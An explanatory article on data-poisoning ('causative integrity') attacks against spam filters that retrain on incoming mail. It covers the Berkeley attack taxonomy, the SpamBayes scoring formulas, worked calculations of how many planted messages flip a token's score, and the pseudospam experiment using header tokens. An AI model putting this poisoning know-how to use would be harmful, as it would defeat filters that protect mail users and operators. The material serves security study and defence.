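# Causative integrity attacks: how retraining on live data can teach a spam filter to let spam through

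## How a spam filter that keeps learning can be taught to miss spam

In a causative integrity attack, an attacker feeds a machine learning system training examples that teach it to accept harmful inputs it should block. The standard illustration is a spam filter that keeps learning from the mail it receives. A spammer first sends harmless messages that use the words of a future advertisement, and the filter learns to treat mail with these words as legitimate. When the spammer then sends the advertisement, the filter lets it into the inbox.

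The term comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended it. Researchers now more often use the term "data poisoning", which covers every attack through training data, whatever the attacker's goal.

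### Learned classifiers

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter classifies email messages as spam or ham, the usual word for legitimate mail. A programmer could write this rule by hand, as a list of forbidden words and senders. A learned classifier instead comes from training, in which someone collects and labels messages, then runs an algorithm that looks for the rule that best reproduces the labels.

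In the notation of Barreno and colleagues, the training set X consists of N pairs (x, y), where x is a message and y its label, 1 for spam and 0 for ham. A learning procedure H takes X and returns a classifier f. Many procedures choose, from some set of candidate rules, the f that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

with the sum running over all pairs in X. The loss ℓ measures how badly the verdict f(x) misses the label y. The term ρ(f) grows with the complexity of the rule, and the weight λ sets how heavily complexity counts. Without that term the procedure might fit the old mail too closely and do badly on anything new.

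A spam filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate message that it marks as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through ("positive" here means malicious). SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each message by the words in it, has a third verdict, "unsure", but Barreno and colleagues treat filtering as a two-way decision because in practice the distinction that matters in most systems is whether the user ever sees the message.

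Nobody can measure a spam filter's error on future mail during training. The error on the training set can stand in for it only if old and new mail are alike. Many learning methods therefore assume stationarity, meaning that the training data and the data the classifier later judges come from the same probability distribution.

### Retraining

Email violates the stationarity assumption even when nobody is attacking the filter's training. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, describe how phishing detectors do well in published tests and then slowly become obsolete as senders change their methods. Such change is called concept drift. It can affect P(x), how often each sort of message arrives, or P(y|x), the probability that a message with given features is spam, or both. A tax deadline that fills inboxes with mail about refunds changes P(x).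 If fraudsters then copy the wording of genuine refund notices, P(y|x) changes too, because messages with that wording are now more likely to be fraudulent.

Legitimate mail also drifts, as people take on new work and gain new correspondents. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, assumes that an organisation keeps up with both kinds of change by retraining its filter periodically, for example every week, on the mail that all its users receive. Unlike most drifting data, spam drifts because somebody changes it on purpose. According to *A Case-Based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering*, this makes it particularly awkward to handle, because spammers are trying to get round the filter. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, observed that data mining researchers had nonetheless generally treated spam filtering as a static task.

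The simplest form of retraining adds the messages received since the last round to the old training set and runs H again. Operators may do this at fixed intervals, or whenever a monitoring program finds that incoming data have moved away from the training data. They also differ in how much old data they keep. As *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) explains, full-history retraining uses everything available so far, while a sliding window keeps only the newest samples. Full-history retraining dilutes an attacker's batch of planted messages with years of accumulated mail, but keeps the batch in the training set for good. In a sliding window, the same batch makes up a larger share of the training set until it drops out.

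Whichever method the operator uses, retraining turns received mail into training mail, and anyone can send mail. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that a system that learns continuously changes its predictions over time, so an adversary has the opportunity to shape the change, and a gradual attack may be hard to detect. Ordinary drift leaves the training data somewhat outdated, but an attacker can make the data misleading by placing errors where they most help a particular spam campaign. Freezing the filter would prevent this, but the filter would then get steadily worse at recognising new spam. Barreno and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff within the learning algorithm, where relying more on prior knowledge makes a learner less able to adapt and relying more on data makes it more vulnerable.

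### Three axes and eight classes

The taxonomy describes an attack by three properties, which can vary independently.

Influence concerns the attacker's access to training. In a causative attack, the attacker changes what the system learns by controlling some of the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the trained classifier already makes, perhaps looking for them by sending test messages and observing the verdicts. In his dissertation, Barreno regarded causative attacks as the more fundamentally *learning* attacks. Cleverly altered inputs can defeat many types of system, but only a system that learns from data can be taught a wrong model.

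The security violation is the kind of harm an attack does. An integrity attack causes false negatives, in which the filter accepts harmful inputs as harmless. An availability attack denies service, usually through false positives, in which the filter blocks mail the user wanted.

Specificity describes how narrow the attacker's target is. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to affect the verdict on one particular input, while in an indiscriminate attack any input from a broad class will do. All three axes are matters of degree, especially specificity.

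With two options on each axis there are eight classes. For a spam filter they look like this:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one particular spam | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any one of several spams | Train the filter to block legitimate mail in general |
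| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one chosen inbox |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

Barreno and colleagues gave each combination of influence and violation its own scenario. In the causative integrity attack, "The spam foretold", a spammer trains the filter to miss a coming campaign. In the causative availability attack, "The rogue filter", the attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words. The filter trains on it, learns to associate those words with spam, and starts to block normal email.

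In an exploratory integrity attack, "the shifty spammer" alters the headers of his spam or swaps words typical of spam for rarer synonyms until a message gets past the filter as already trained. He needs some way to find out whether the change worked, and a garbled advertisement sells less. The paper's example of an exploratory availability attack is a spam campaign sent under the victim's address. Bounce messages, holiday replies and angry complaints then bury the victim's real mail. According to the paper, such attacks on the learning part of a system are uncommon, probably because someone who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has easier ways to do it.

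The 2006 paper uses the same axes but different examples, and it defines availability differently. Its running example is a network intrusion detector, a program that classifies network events as normal or as intrusions, and Barreno and colleagues there use "attack" for attacks on the learner and "intrusion" for attacks on the computers behind it. In that paper, an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. The 2010 version ties availability mainly to false positives. If a filter misses so much spam that its owner switches it off, it has suffered an availability attack by the 2006 definition, but by the 2010 definition this looks like an integrity attack. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, went back to counting both kinds of error in their definition of availability, though their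 explanation of it mentions only false positives. They also added privacy as a third violation, for attackers who want to extract confidential information from the learner.

### The spam foretold

In this scenario, a spammer has a new advertisement to send to a victim whose filter periodically retrains on new messages. Barreno and colleagues give an admittedly trivial example: "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before sending it, the spammer rearranges its words into harmless advice, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", and mails that to the victim.

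The sales pitch and the advice mean different things to a human reader, but a unigram filter cannot detect that difference because it considers words one at a time and ignores their order. Apart from capitals and punctuation, both texts contain the same nine words: buy, do, it, now, really, want, watch, what, you. The advice uses "you" twice and the pitch uses it once, but a filter that checks only which words occur ignores the count too. The classifier therefore receives the same input x for both texts and computes the same f(x), so if the filter passes the advice, it also passes the pitch.

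The harmless messages arrive and go into the training set as ham. At the next retraining, H fits a new classifier to data in which this combination of words carries the label 0. The spammer then launches the campaign, and the filter lets it through. The spammer has caused concept drift, a change in P(y|x), because the nine words indicated ham during training but indicate spam afterwards. If someone labels the campaign's messages correctly, those messages enter the next round of training as spam and begin to undo the damage, so the attack may work for only a few days against a victim who retrains weekly.

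This attack can work without a false label. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner has some way of obtaining true labels, such as manual classification, and a message that sells nothing can honestly be labeled ham. But a recipient might just as reasonably put an odd message from a stranger in the spam folder, and then the attack backfires, because the filter learns to distrust the words that the spammer wants to use. When Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, they made the contamination assumption, that some of the attacker's mail ends up in training, but they also assumed that all such mail is labeled spam. That restriction suited the availability attacks they wanted to test, but it excluded this attack, which needs the ham label. They noted only that integrity attacks become easier if the attacker can create training messages labeled ham.

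Barreno and colleagues state two limits, the main one being that the filter must retrain on the planted messages before the campaign begins. A spammer who does not know the retraining schedule would have to keep sending the harmless version and wait. The attack cannot work on a filter that never retrains.

The filter may also be harder to mis-train when the future spam contains words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra". Suppose that "Viagra" has appeared in 2,000 spam messages and no legitimate ones. If the spammer gets fifty harmless messages containing the word into the training set, spam still accounts for 2,000 of the 2,050 messages with that word, or about 98 per cent. But if "watch" has appeared in 40 spam and 40 legitimate messages, fifty harmless messages containing it lower its spam share from 50 per cent to 31. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about attacks in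 the opposite direction, where a few attack emails quickly change the filter's estimates for rare words because those estimates rest on little evidence. The attack is therefore much better suited to spam for a new product described in innocuous words than to spam for products that spammers commonly advertise.

The attack is targeted if the spammer needs a specific message to get through, such as one finished advertisement. It is indiscriminate if the spam is polymorphic, meaning that it exists in many variants, and the retrained filter can miss any one of them, because the whole campaign can then use that variant. The indiscriminate attack is probably easier, since the spammer can drop variants whose words are hard to get the filter to accept.

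Barreno and colleagues present the spam foretold as hypothetical, and their 2010 paper does not test it. They wrote that known attacks by real spammers on deployed filters tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, in which the sender disguises the spam and leaves training alone. An earlier version of the scenario, "The intrusion foretold" in Barreno's 2008 dissertation, is about an attacker who sends harmless network traffic resembling a new virus so that an intrusion detector will fail to block the virus. The email version still describes the spammer as sending "non-intrusion traffic".

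### The causative game

To analyse such attacks, Barreno and colleagues model them as a game between a defender and an attacker. Each outcome has a cost, and for simplicity the authors suppose that whatever costs the defender brings the attacker a similar benefit. The causative game runs in this order:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_T for influencing the training data and a procedure A_E for influencing the data that the classifier will judge later.
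3. A_T determines a distribution P_T, and the training set X is a sample from it.
4. Training produces the classifier f = H(X).
5. A_E, which may make use of X and f, determines a distribution P_E, and the evaluation set E is a sample from it.
6. The players add up the cost C(x, f(x), y) over all messages in E.

The players make choices only in steps 1 and 2. Those choices and chance determine everything afterwards. In the watch example, the attacker uses A_T to mix the harmless advice into the victim's ordinary mail and A_E to send the sales pitch.

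The exploratory game has no A_T. The training data come from a fixed, possibly unknown distribution, and the attacker chooses only A_E. The final cost depends on how f performs on E. An exploratory attacker controls only E, whereas a causative attacker also influences f and can prepare errors in advance instead of searching for them. The other two axes of the taxonomy determine the shape of the cost function without changing the order of moves. An integrity attack places high costs on false negatives, while an availability attack places them on false positives. Targeted attacks concentrate the cost on a few messages, and indiscriminate attacks spread it widely.

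So far each move happens once. A filter that retrains every week is closer to what the authors call an iterated game, in which the moves repeat and each player tries to minimise its total cost, knowing everything that happened in earlier rounds. A spammer whose first batch of harmless messages had no effect can revise the second.

The model is generous to the attacker. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and in many cases something about the training set, and they defend this as the custom of computer security, where it is safer to overestimate an opponent. What they do not grant is unlimited control over the data, since someone who writes the entire training set leaves the learner with little to learn. The interesting quantity is the fraction β of the training set that the attacker controls. The authors cite a general result that Kearns and Li published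 in 1993 for a standard mathematical model of learning, in which the learner succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule that errs on at most a share ε of new examples. An attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β can in general prevent this if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a filter that may misjudge at most 5 per cent of its mail, the threshold is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent of the training data. This bound concerns the overall error rate, so a spammer who wants only one advertisement to pass may well need a smaller share. Barreno and colleagues point out that the bound also does not apply to every learning system. The effort an attacker needs has to be worked out separately for each learner, as the group had done in 2006 for one very simple outlier detector.

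### Current terms

The concepts in the Berkeley vocabulary now mostly go by other names. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by the stage at which they happen. Attacks during training are poisoning attacks. When the attacker works through the training data, the attack is called data poisoning, which corresponds to "causative". Evasion means altering an input at deployment so that a finished model misjudges it, and corresponds to an exploratory integrity attack. "Exploratory" also covered probing a classifier for information about its training data, but Vassilev and colleagues put attacks with that purpose under privacy.

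The two taxonomies match less closely on the kind of harm. NIST's taxonomy also distinguishes integrity from availability, but for poisoning it largely merges that distinction with specificity. Availability poisoning degrades the model indiscriminately. Integrity poisoning comes mainly in two forms: targeted poisoning, which changes the verdict on a small number of chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning, which teaches the model to misjudge any input containing a particular trigger pattern. This leaves no obvious place for an attack that makes a detector miss harmful inputs across the board, which Barreno and colleagues would call causative, integrity and indiscriminate. For example, operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation, and an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can cause the detector to miss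 real attacks later. NIST's taxonomy lists this case under availability poisoning, even though the harm consists of false negatives.

Vassilev and colleagues use the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. The predicted spam attack would take place under this condition, because the spammer writes the message but the recipient or the mail provider decides whether it is spam. Vassilev and colleagues consider this a realistic threat model for supervised learning, though they think poisoning in general is difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. In the real cases they describe, the attackers gained that control after the system's release by relying on its continuous updates.

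## The pseudospam attack on the SpamBayes filter

The Berkeley group left the spam foretold as a hypothetical case, but it tested a related attack on a filter that people were using. The spammer first sends what the group called pseudospam, mail with a harmless-looking body and the same headers as his future spam. If the recipient trains the filter on this mail as ham, the filter learns that those headers indicate ham and may then pass advertisements that carry them. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009) presented three attacks on SpamBayes, and this was the one meant to bring spam directly into the inbox. The other two, the dictionary attack and the focused attack, make the filter block legitimate mail.

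### How SpamBayes scores a message

Programmers from the Python community started SpamBayes in August 2002, soon after Paul Graham published an essay on filtering spam by word statistics. Most people used it to filter their own mail, according to Meyer in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues chose it as their target in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, partly because it was popular, with over 700,000 downloads, and partly because it relies on learning alone. SpamAssassin, another widely used filter, uses the same learning algorithm but combines it with other methods, so poisoning the learner might do less damage there.

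SpamBayes breaks a message into tokens. Most are words from the body, but some are parts of web addresses or headers. Headers are the lines above the body that record the sender, recipients, subject, date and the servers that relayed the message. The filter records only whether each token occurs, so a message becomes a list of ones and zeros, one for each token in the filter's vocabulary. According to SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009), the filter skips words of fewer than three characters, so it would use only seven of the nine words in the watch advertisement.

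SpamBayes' *Background Reading* explains that the program splits many headers into pieces and tags each piece with the header's name. It also counts the recipients and records the nearest power of two. Some tokens record only how often a header line appears. In *Tokenizing ideas (images, attachments)*, Meyer explained that "header:Received:1" means the message has one Received line. An optional setting extracts the names and numerical addresses of mail servers. Its code, which a developer posted in the mailing-list thread *There Can Be Only One*, turns the address 192.0.2.17 into four nested tokens: 192, 192.0, 192.0.2 and the full address. A spammer who switches to 192.0.2.18 still produces the first three tokens.

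For each token, training comes down to counting. Let Ns and Nh be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and let ns and nh be the numbers of those messages that contain the token. The raw score is

P = Nh·ns / (Nh·ns + Ns·nh)

If a token occurs in 10 per cent of spam and 2 per cent of ham, P is 10/12, or about 0.83. Robinson, who proposed most of the method, explains in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* that P estimates how likely a message with the token would be to be spam if half of all mail were spam. Real inboxes may hold 10 or 90 per cent spam, but Robinson wanted the filter to judge a message by its own characteristics, regardless of what else the user receives.

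The raw score is unreliable for rare tokens. A word that has appeared once, in a spam message, has P = 1, although one message proves very little. Robinson therefore smooths the score:

q = (s·x + n·P) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the token, x is the score of a word the filter has never seen, and s is the weight given to x, measured in messages. With the usual values x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word seen only in spam gets a token score q of 0.75 after one message and 0.95 after ten. Without smoothing, a word seen only in ham would score exactly 0, and because the message score depends on a product of token scores, that one word could get any spam through the filter.

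To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes at most 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any token that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, which statisticians use to pool the results of independent tests. If m independent numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then −2 times the sum of their logarithms follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, so one can calculate how surprising a given set of low numbers is. With F for the cumulative form of that distribution, SpamBayes computes

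S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln q)

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − q))

I = (S + 1 − H) / 2

S and H can be calculated by hand for a short message. If p is the product of the m token scores q, and L = −ln p, then S = p·(1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(m−1)/(m−1)!). The same formula gives H if p is instead the product of the values 1 − q.

The filter needs two tests because a product is far more sensitive to changes in numbers near 0 than in numbers near 1. In Robinson's example, changing a factor from 0.01 to 0.001 divides the product by ten, while changing one from 0.51 to 0.501 hardly matters. S therefore drops mainly when a message has many ham words, whose scores lie near 0, and H drops mainly when it has many spam words. A typical spam has a high S and a low H, so its message score I is close to 1, and typical ham has a score close to 0. If a message contains strong evidence of both kinds, such as a spam forwarded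 to a friend during a conversation about spam, S and H both fall to nearly 0 and I is near 0.5.

Robinson admits that the words in an email are not independent, but he argues that this mostly helps, because related words push a message's score decisively one way or the other.

Nelson and colleagues give the default thresholds as 0.15 and 0.9. A message that scores up to 0.15 is ham, one that scores above 0.9 is spam, and anything between is unsure. The SpamBayes FAQ and Meyer give the lower default as 0.2. This difference matters little for the attack, because the lower threshold only separates ham from unsure and doesn't affect which messages the filter labels as spam. Depending on the user's email program, unsure mail may stay in the inbox, be filed with the spam or go into its own folder.

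### What 200 planted messages do to a token

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages. An attacker then gets 200 more messages into the training set as ham, all containing a certain token. These 200 messages make up slightly under 2 per cent of the enlarged set.

Take a header token that has appeared in five spam messages and no ham, such as part of the address of a server that the spammer has only recently begun to use. Before the attack, P = 1 and q = (0.5 + 5)/6, or about 0.92. After it, Nh is 5,200 and nh is 200, so

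P = 5,200 × 5 / (5,200 × 5 + 5,000 × 200) ≈ 0.025

and q is about 0.03. The token used to be good evidence of spam and is now very strong evidence of ham. The same calculation for two other tokens gives quite different results:

| Where the token occurred before the attack | Token score before | Token score after | Planted messages needed to bring the score to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 spam, no ham | 0.92 | 0.03 | 5 |
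| 40 spam, 10 ham | 0.79 | 0.17 | about 30 |
| 2,000 spam, no ham | over 0.999 | 0.91 | about 3,300 |

SpamBayes estimates each token's score only from the messages that contain that token and the overall totals. The attacker therefore has to outweigh only the few messages in which his token has already occurred, rather than 10,000. For the server address, there are five. Smoothing does little to prevent this because it counts for only one message. It keeps the filter from drawing a firm conclusion from a single email, but it has little effect against 200.

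The third token is safer, but not as safe as it looks in the table. Its q falls only from over 0.999 to 0.91, but H depends on the logarithm of 1 − q. The token's contribution, −ln(1 − q), falls from 8.3 to 2.4, so the token loses more than two thirds of its weight as evidence of spam.

Header tokens alone can change how the filter classifies a whole message. Suppose an advertisement has nine usable tokens, far fewer than most real email. Three are body words with scores of 0.9, and six are header tokens like the one in the first row. Before the attack, S is practically 1 and H is under 0.001, so I is almost exactly 1 and the message goes to the spam folder. The attacker then plants 200 harmless messages that contain all six header tokens and none of the three body words. S falls below 0.001 and H rises to 0.72, so I drops to 0.14, just low enough for the filter to deliver the advertisement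 as ham.

If the three body words are instead as strongly associated with spam as the one in the last row, and the harmless messages do not contain them, their scores stay above 0.999. S and H are then both close to 0, and I is 0.5. The filter has strong evidence for both spam and ham, so it labels the message unsure. Poisoned headers can therefore get a moderately worded advertisement classified as ham and can move even a blatant one from spam to unsure.

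### The contamination assumption

The contamination assumption is that some of the attacker's mail ends up in the training data. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues defended it for three ways of retraining. If the victim retrains on all received mail, that automatically includes the attacker's messages. If the victim labels a training set by hand, the attack messages go in as spam because they are spam. If the victim retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter misclassifies. The paper leaves aside users who look through their training data and remove suspicious messages.

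The Berkeley researchers assume that the victim trains all attack mail as spam, and that the attacker can write any message body but can't alter the headers. The first assumption makes their other results more worrying. A dictionary attack, which works like the rogue filter, requires its messages to be labeled as spam, so careful users are no safer from it than careless ones.

The pseudospam attack lifts the restriction on labels but keeps the one on headers. The spammer needs his harmless mail and his later advertisements to have similar headers. He does not have to forge them, because many will match if he sends both kinds of mail in the same way.

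SpamBayes' developers had considered how spammers might exploit headers. Montanaro (2003), in *default to mine_received_headers=True*, reported adding a token for the words "may be forged", which the mail server program Sendmail attaches to some headers. Another developer, Tim Peters, approved and commented that the clues to worry about were those that spammers could inject to push mail towards ham. His concern was what a spammer might write into a message to fool a trained filter, whereas pseudospam works during training and turns the spammer's genuine headers into ham clues.

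### Why anyone would train it as ham

The body of a pseudospam email advertises nothing, because users would not label an advertisement as ham. The text comes from newspaper articles, journals, books or real correspondence, and only the headers teach the filter what the spammer wants it to learn. A spammer with full control over what the victim trains as ham would not need this disguise. He could send the advertisement itself a few hundred times and teach the filter to accept every token in it.

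The attack exploits the fact that users label a message by reading its body and seldom look at headers other than the sender and subject, while SpamBayes learns from the body and all the headers. SpamBayes' documentation reports that its developers could build very good classifiers from the headers alone in their tests. A label that fits the body can therefore be seriously misleading about the headers.

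Something similar happened to several SpamBayes users by accident. They had labeled their training messages correctly, but the spam was current and the ham was old, so the program "very quickly picked up" that any message dated 2001 was ham.

Blaine Nelson, the first author of the 2008 paper, gives two reasons why users might train pseudospam as ham. Some people do not find an odd but non-commercial message offensive enough to mark as spam. Others do not bother to correct the filter's mistakes before it retrains. Nelson concedes that this justification is weaker than the one for the dictionary and focused attacks, which only require users to label spam as spam.

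The program's interface makes the second reason more plausible. When a user reviews new mail on SpamBayes' web page, the ham or spam box for each message is already ticked according to the filter's guess. The SpamBayes FAQ presents this as a convenience, since the user need only "correct the odd mistake". The filter will often guess that pseudospam is ham. For example, a message with the same six header tokens, each still at 0.92, and twenty ordinary body words with scores of 0.1 has a message score of about 0.01. The harmless body outweighs the suspicious headers, so SpamBayes ticks the ham box, and a user in a hurry may click "Train" without correcting it.

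The attack still needs users to label most of the planted messages as ham. If they train half of the 200 messages as spam and half as ham, the header token in the example scores 0.51, and SpamBayes ignores tokens that close to 0.5. If a quarter are trained as spam, the token scores 0.27, compared with 0.03 if all of them are trained as ham. Nelson and colleagues had in mind an organisation that trains one filter on everybody's mail. The spammer can spread his messages over many recipients there and hope that most won't label them as spam, but each recipient who does cancels out roughly one who doesn't. At webmail providers, a spammer may be able to open accounts and label the messages himself.

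The choice of training mail matters at least as much. Nelson assumes that many users train on everything they receive. The FAQ suggests that, after an initial ten or twenty messages of each kind, users should be able to train only on mistakes and unsure messages. Under that routine, a pseudospam message with a score of 0.01 would never enter the training set, because the filter has confidently classified it as ham and the user has no reason to correct it. The spammer would have to write messages that the filter scores as unsure and the user then marks as ham. Training on each of these would make the next one look more like ham to the filter. Once they no longer scored as unsure, training on them would stop, perhaps well before the headers became strong enough evidence of ham to get an advertisement past the filter.

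### The experiment

The researchers tested the attack on email from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which ran a public comparison of spam filters. The collection contains 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages. It builds on the archive of the energy company Enron, and its creators tried to add spam without introducing artefacts that would set it apart. This is especially important for an attack that works through headers. SpamBayes' developers at first ignored headers because their test ham and spam came from different sources, and the headers revealed which was which.

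The main test used inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and ran as follows:

1. Train SpamBayes on the clean inbox, to have a filter for comparison.
2. Pick a spam message at random and take its headers as the base for the attack.
3. Combine these headers with the bodies of ham messages. The header fields that affect how a mail program interprets the body come from the ham message, so that the result is a realistic email.
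4. Add the combined messages to the training set as ham, in growing numbers, and train a new filter each time. The attack messages made up 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and finally 10 per cent of the training set, or from about 10 to about 1,100 messages.
5. Measure how each filter classifies messages that were not in its training set.

The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the inbox into ten parts, trained the filter on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once.

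Without an attack, SpamBayes labelled about 10 per cent of the target spam as ham or unsure. When attack messages made up 1 per cent of the training set, that share rose to more than 80 per cent. (Nelson puts this at "a few hundred" messages, but 1 per cent of such an inbox is only about a hundred.) When the attacker controlled less than 10 per cent of the training set, the share reached almost 90 per cent.

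Most of the damage thus came from the first hundred messages or so, as expected from the scoring formula. The score of a header token previously seen in five spam messages falls from 0.92 to 0.05 after 101 planted messages. A further thousand lower it to 0.006, but at 0.05 the token already counted strongly towards ham.

The attack hardly affected mail from anyone but the attacker. SpamBayes still caught other spam, which generally had different headers, and still delivered ham. Some legitimate messages may even have become less likely to be blocked, because the harmless bodies gave the filter more examples of ordinary language. This is a considerable advantage for the attacker over the dictionary attack, which succeeds by making the filter so bad that its owner notices.

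Nelson also found that varying the size of the inbox between 2,000 and 10,000 messages, or the proportion of spam between 50 and 90 per cent, made little difference to the attacks. They depend instead on the attacker's share of the messages. Twenty messages are about 1 per cent of a 2,000-message inbox, so a patient attacker who has the victim's email address could carry out the attack.

The test favours the attacker in two ways. The first is that it counts messages classified as unsure as successes. Nelson writes that the victim will *see* almost 90 per cent of the target spam, but he will see the unsure messages only if he looks where his email program puts them. He probably will look. Meyer reports that SpamBayes typically classified between 1 and 5 per cent of mail as unsure, and that users were more willing to go through these few messages than through the whole spam folder. But they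 would also be more likely to spot an advertisement there and to train it correctly as spam.

The second is that every attack message had headers copied from the spam that the attacker wanted to deliver. A spammer who sends everything from one machine with one program may come close to this. One who sends through thousands of hijacked computers would have much less control over the headers on his advertisements, and harmless mail from one computer would do little to get advertisements from another past the filter. The copied headers presumably included the subject line, which SpamBayes also reads. If so, the filter was learning some of the advertisement's words as ham, and for the attack to work, a real recipient would have had to accept a newspaper article with a spammer's subject line as legitimate mail.

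The result therefore shows that SpamBayes is highly vulnerable once the harmless mail is in the training set as ham. It cannot show how often that would happen, because the researchers assigned the ham labels themselves instead of asking real users to label the pseudospam.

### The same mail trained as spam

The researchers also studied what happens when the disguise fails and the user trains pseudospam as spam. Although this training gives the filter more evidence against the spammer's headers, it made the filter slightly worse at catching other spam. As the number of attack messages grew, the share of normal spam that SpamBayes classified as ham or unsure rose to nearly 15 per cent. The attack had no substantial effect on normal ham.

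Nelson calls this surprising and does not explain it. The formula for the raw score suggests a likely cause. Each attack message added to the training set as spam increases Ns, the total number of spam messages. If a token does not appear in the attack messages, its ns stays the same, so it appears in a smaller share of all spam and P falls. If attack messages make up 10 per cent of the training set, Ns grows from 5,000 to about 6,100. The score of the token in the second row of the table, with 40 spam and 10 ham messages, then drops from 0.79 to 0.76, even though no new message contains it.

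The change is small, but it simultaneously affects every ordinary spam word that also appears in some ham, and it could lower the scores of messages just above the 0.9 threshold enough to fall below it. Words that occur only in spam are unaffected, because their P is 1 whatever the totals are. Nelson describes the same side effect in the focused attack, where sending many similar messages raises the scores of the words in them and lowers the scores of words not in them.

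Training on harmless text as spam must also have some opposite effect, because it raises the spam scores of everyday words, which spam contains too. The measured increase in missed spam suggests that the dilution was stronger. A spammer loses little by trying the attack. If the recipient is fooled, the spammer's campaign gets through, and if not, the filter becomes somewhat worse at catching spam in general, though it will give his own headers higher spam scores than before.

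### Trusted headers without an attacker

SpamBayes can learn to treat the wrong headers as evidence of ham even when nobody is attacking it. Meyer, a member of the development team, entered the program in the 2005 TREC comparison, where one of the private test collections contained 6,231 ham and 775 spam messages. About 3,000 of the ham messages came from mailing lists. List software adds the same elements to every message it distributes, so training on these messages led the filter to associate the resulting tokens very strongly with ham. Spam sent through a list contained the same tokens, and a version of SpamBayes that trained on every message classified 40 of these spam messages as ham.

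A second version, which trained only on its mistakes, let 8 through. It also used pairs of words as tokens, so the training routine may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the argument that a filter is harder to mislead if it does not train on mail it already accepts. Meyer's preferred remedy was to filter the mail before the list software added anything to it.

Mailing lists had built up this trust with thousands of genuine messages. A pseudospammer has to build it with fake ones, and each advertisement that a user reports reduces it. In the worked example, 200 harmless messages lower a rare header token's score to 0.03. If the user then correctly trains the advertisements as spam, about 195 of them bring the score back to 0.5. Against a filter that keeps its full history, the spammer therefore needs roughly one harmless message for each reported advertisement. The reports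 take effect only when the filter retrains, and until then he can send as many advertisements as he likes.

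## False "not spam" reports at webmail providers

The pseudospam experiment did not show whether any spammer had ever mis-trained a working filter. Spam filter developers had argued about this for years under the name "Bayesian poisoning", with little evidence that spammers were doing it. The name refers to Bayesian filters such as SpamBayes, which judge a message by the word statistics of earlier mail. Better evidence came later from webmail providers, which let users correct a shared filter by clicking "not spam".

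### The case for doubt

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that opinions on whether poisoning worked matched commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that it worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little effect. Graham-Cumming, who worked on a Bayesian filter called POPFile, therefore reviewed the published tests.

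Most of these studies tested an exploratory attack, in which a spammer pads an advertisement with innocent words to get it past a finished filter without affecting its training. Random words mostly failed. In Graham-Cumming's own 2004 test, only 0.04 per cent of the padded messages got through. Wittel and Wu, also in 2004, did get spam past SpamBayes by adding 100 random words or 50 common English ones, but critics objected that their test messages had hardly any headers, which such filters rely on heavily. Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that words typical of legitimate mail worked much better than random ones.

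A spammer rarely knows which words those are, since they include the names of the recipient's friends and the vocabulary of his job. Graham-Cumming found some by sending 10,000 messages to one user, each with a remote image that revealed whether it had arrived. This method fails if the recipient's mail program does not load remote images.

Only two of the tests involved an attack on training. In the first, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one case and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. This was an availability attack, and the Berkeley group's dictionary attack later worked in much the same way.

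The second was Graham-Cumming's own, a causative integrity attack. His filter retrained on every message it received, using its own verdict as the label. He sent it spam whose body was a random eight-letter string, with headers from real spam so that the filter would always recognise it. Each message raised the spam count without containing any of the usual spam words, so those words lost weight. The same thing probably happened in SpamBayes when it trained on pseudospam as spam.

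The attack worked, but Graham-Cumming needed 341,700 one-word messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each. The filter's detection rate fell from 99.8 per cent to just under 97. An operator could prevent this by deleting rare words from the database or by not training on every message. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

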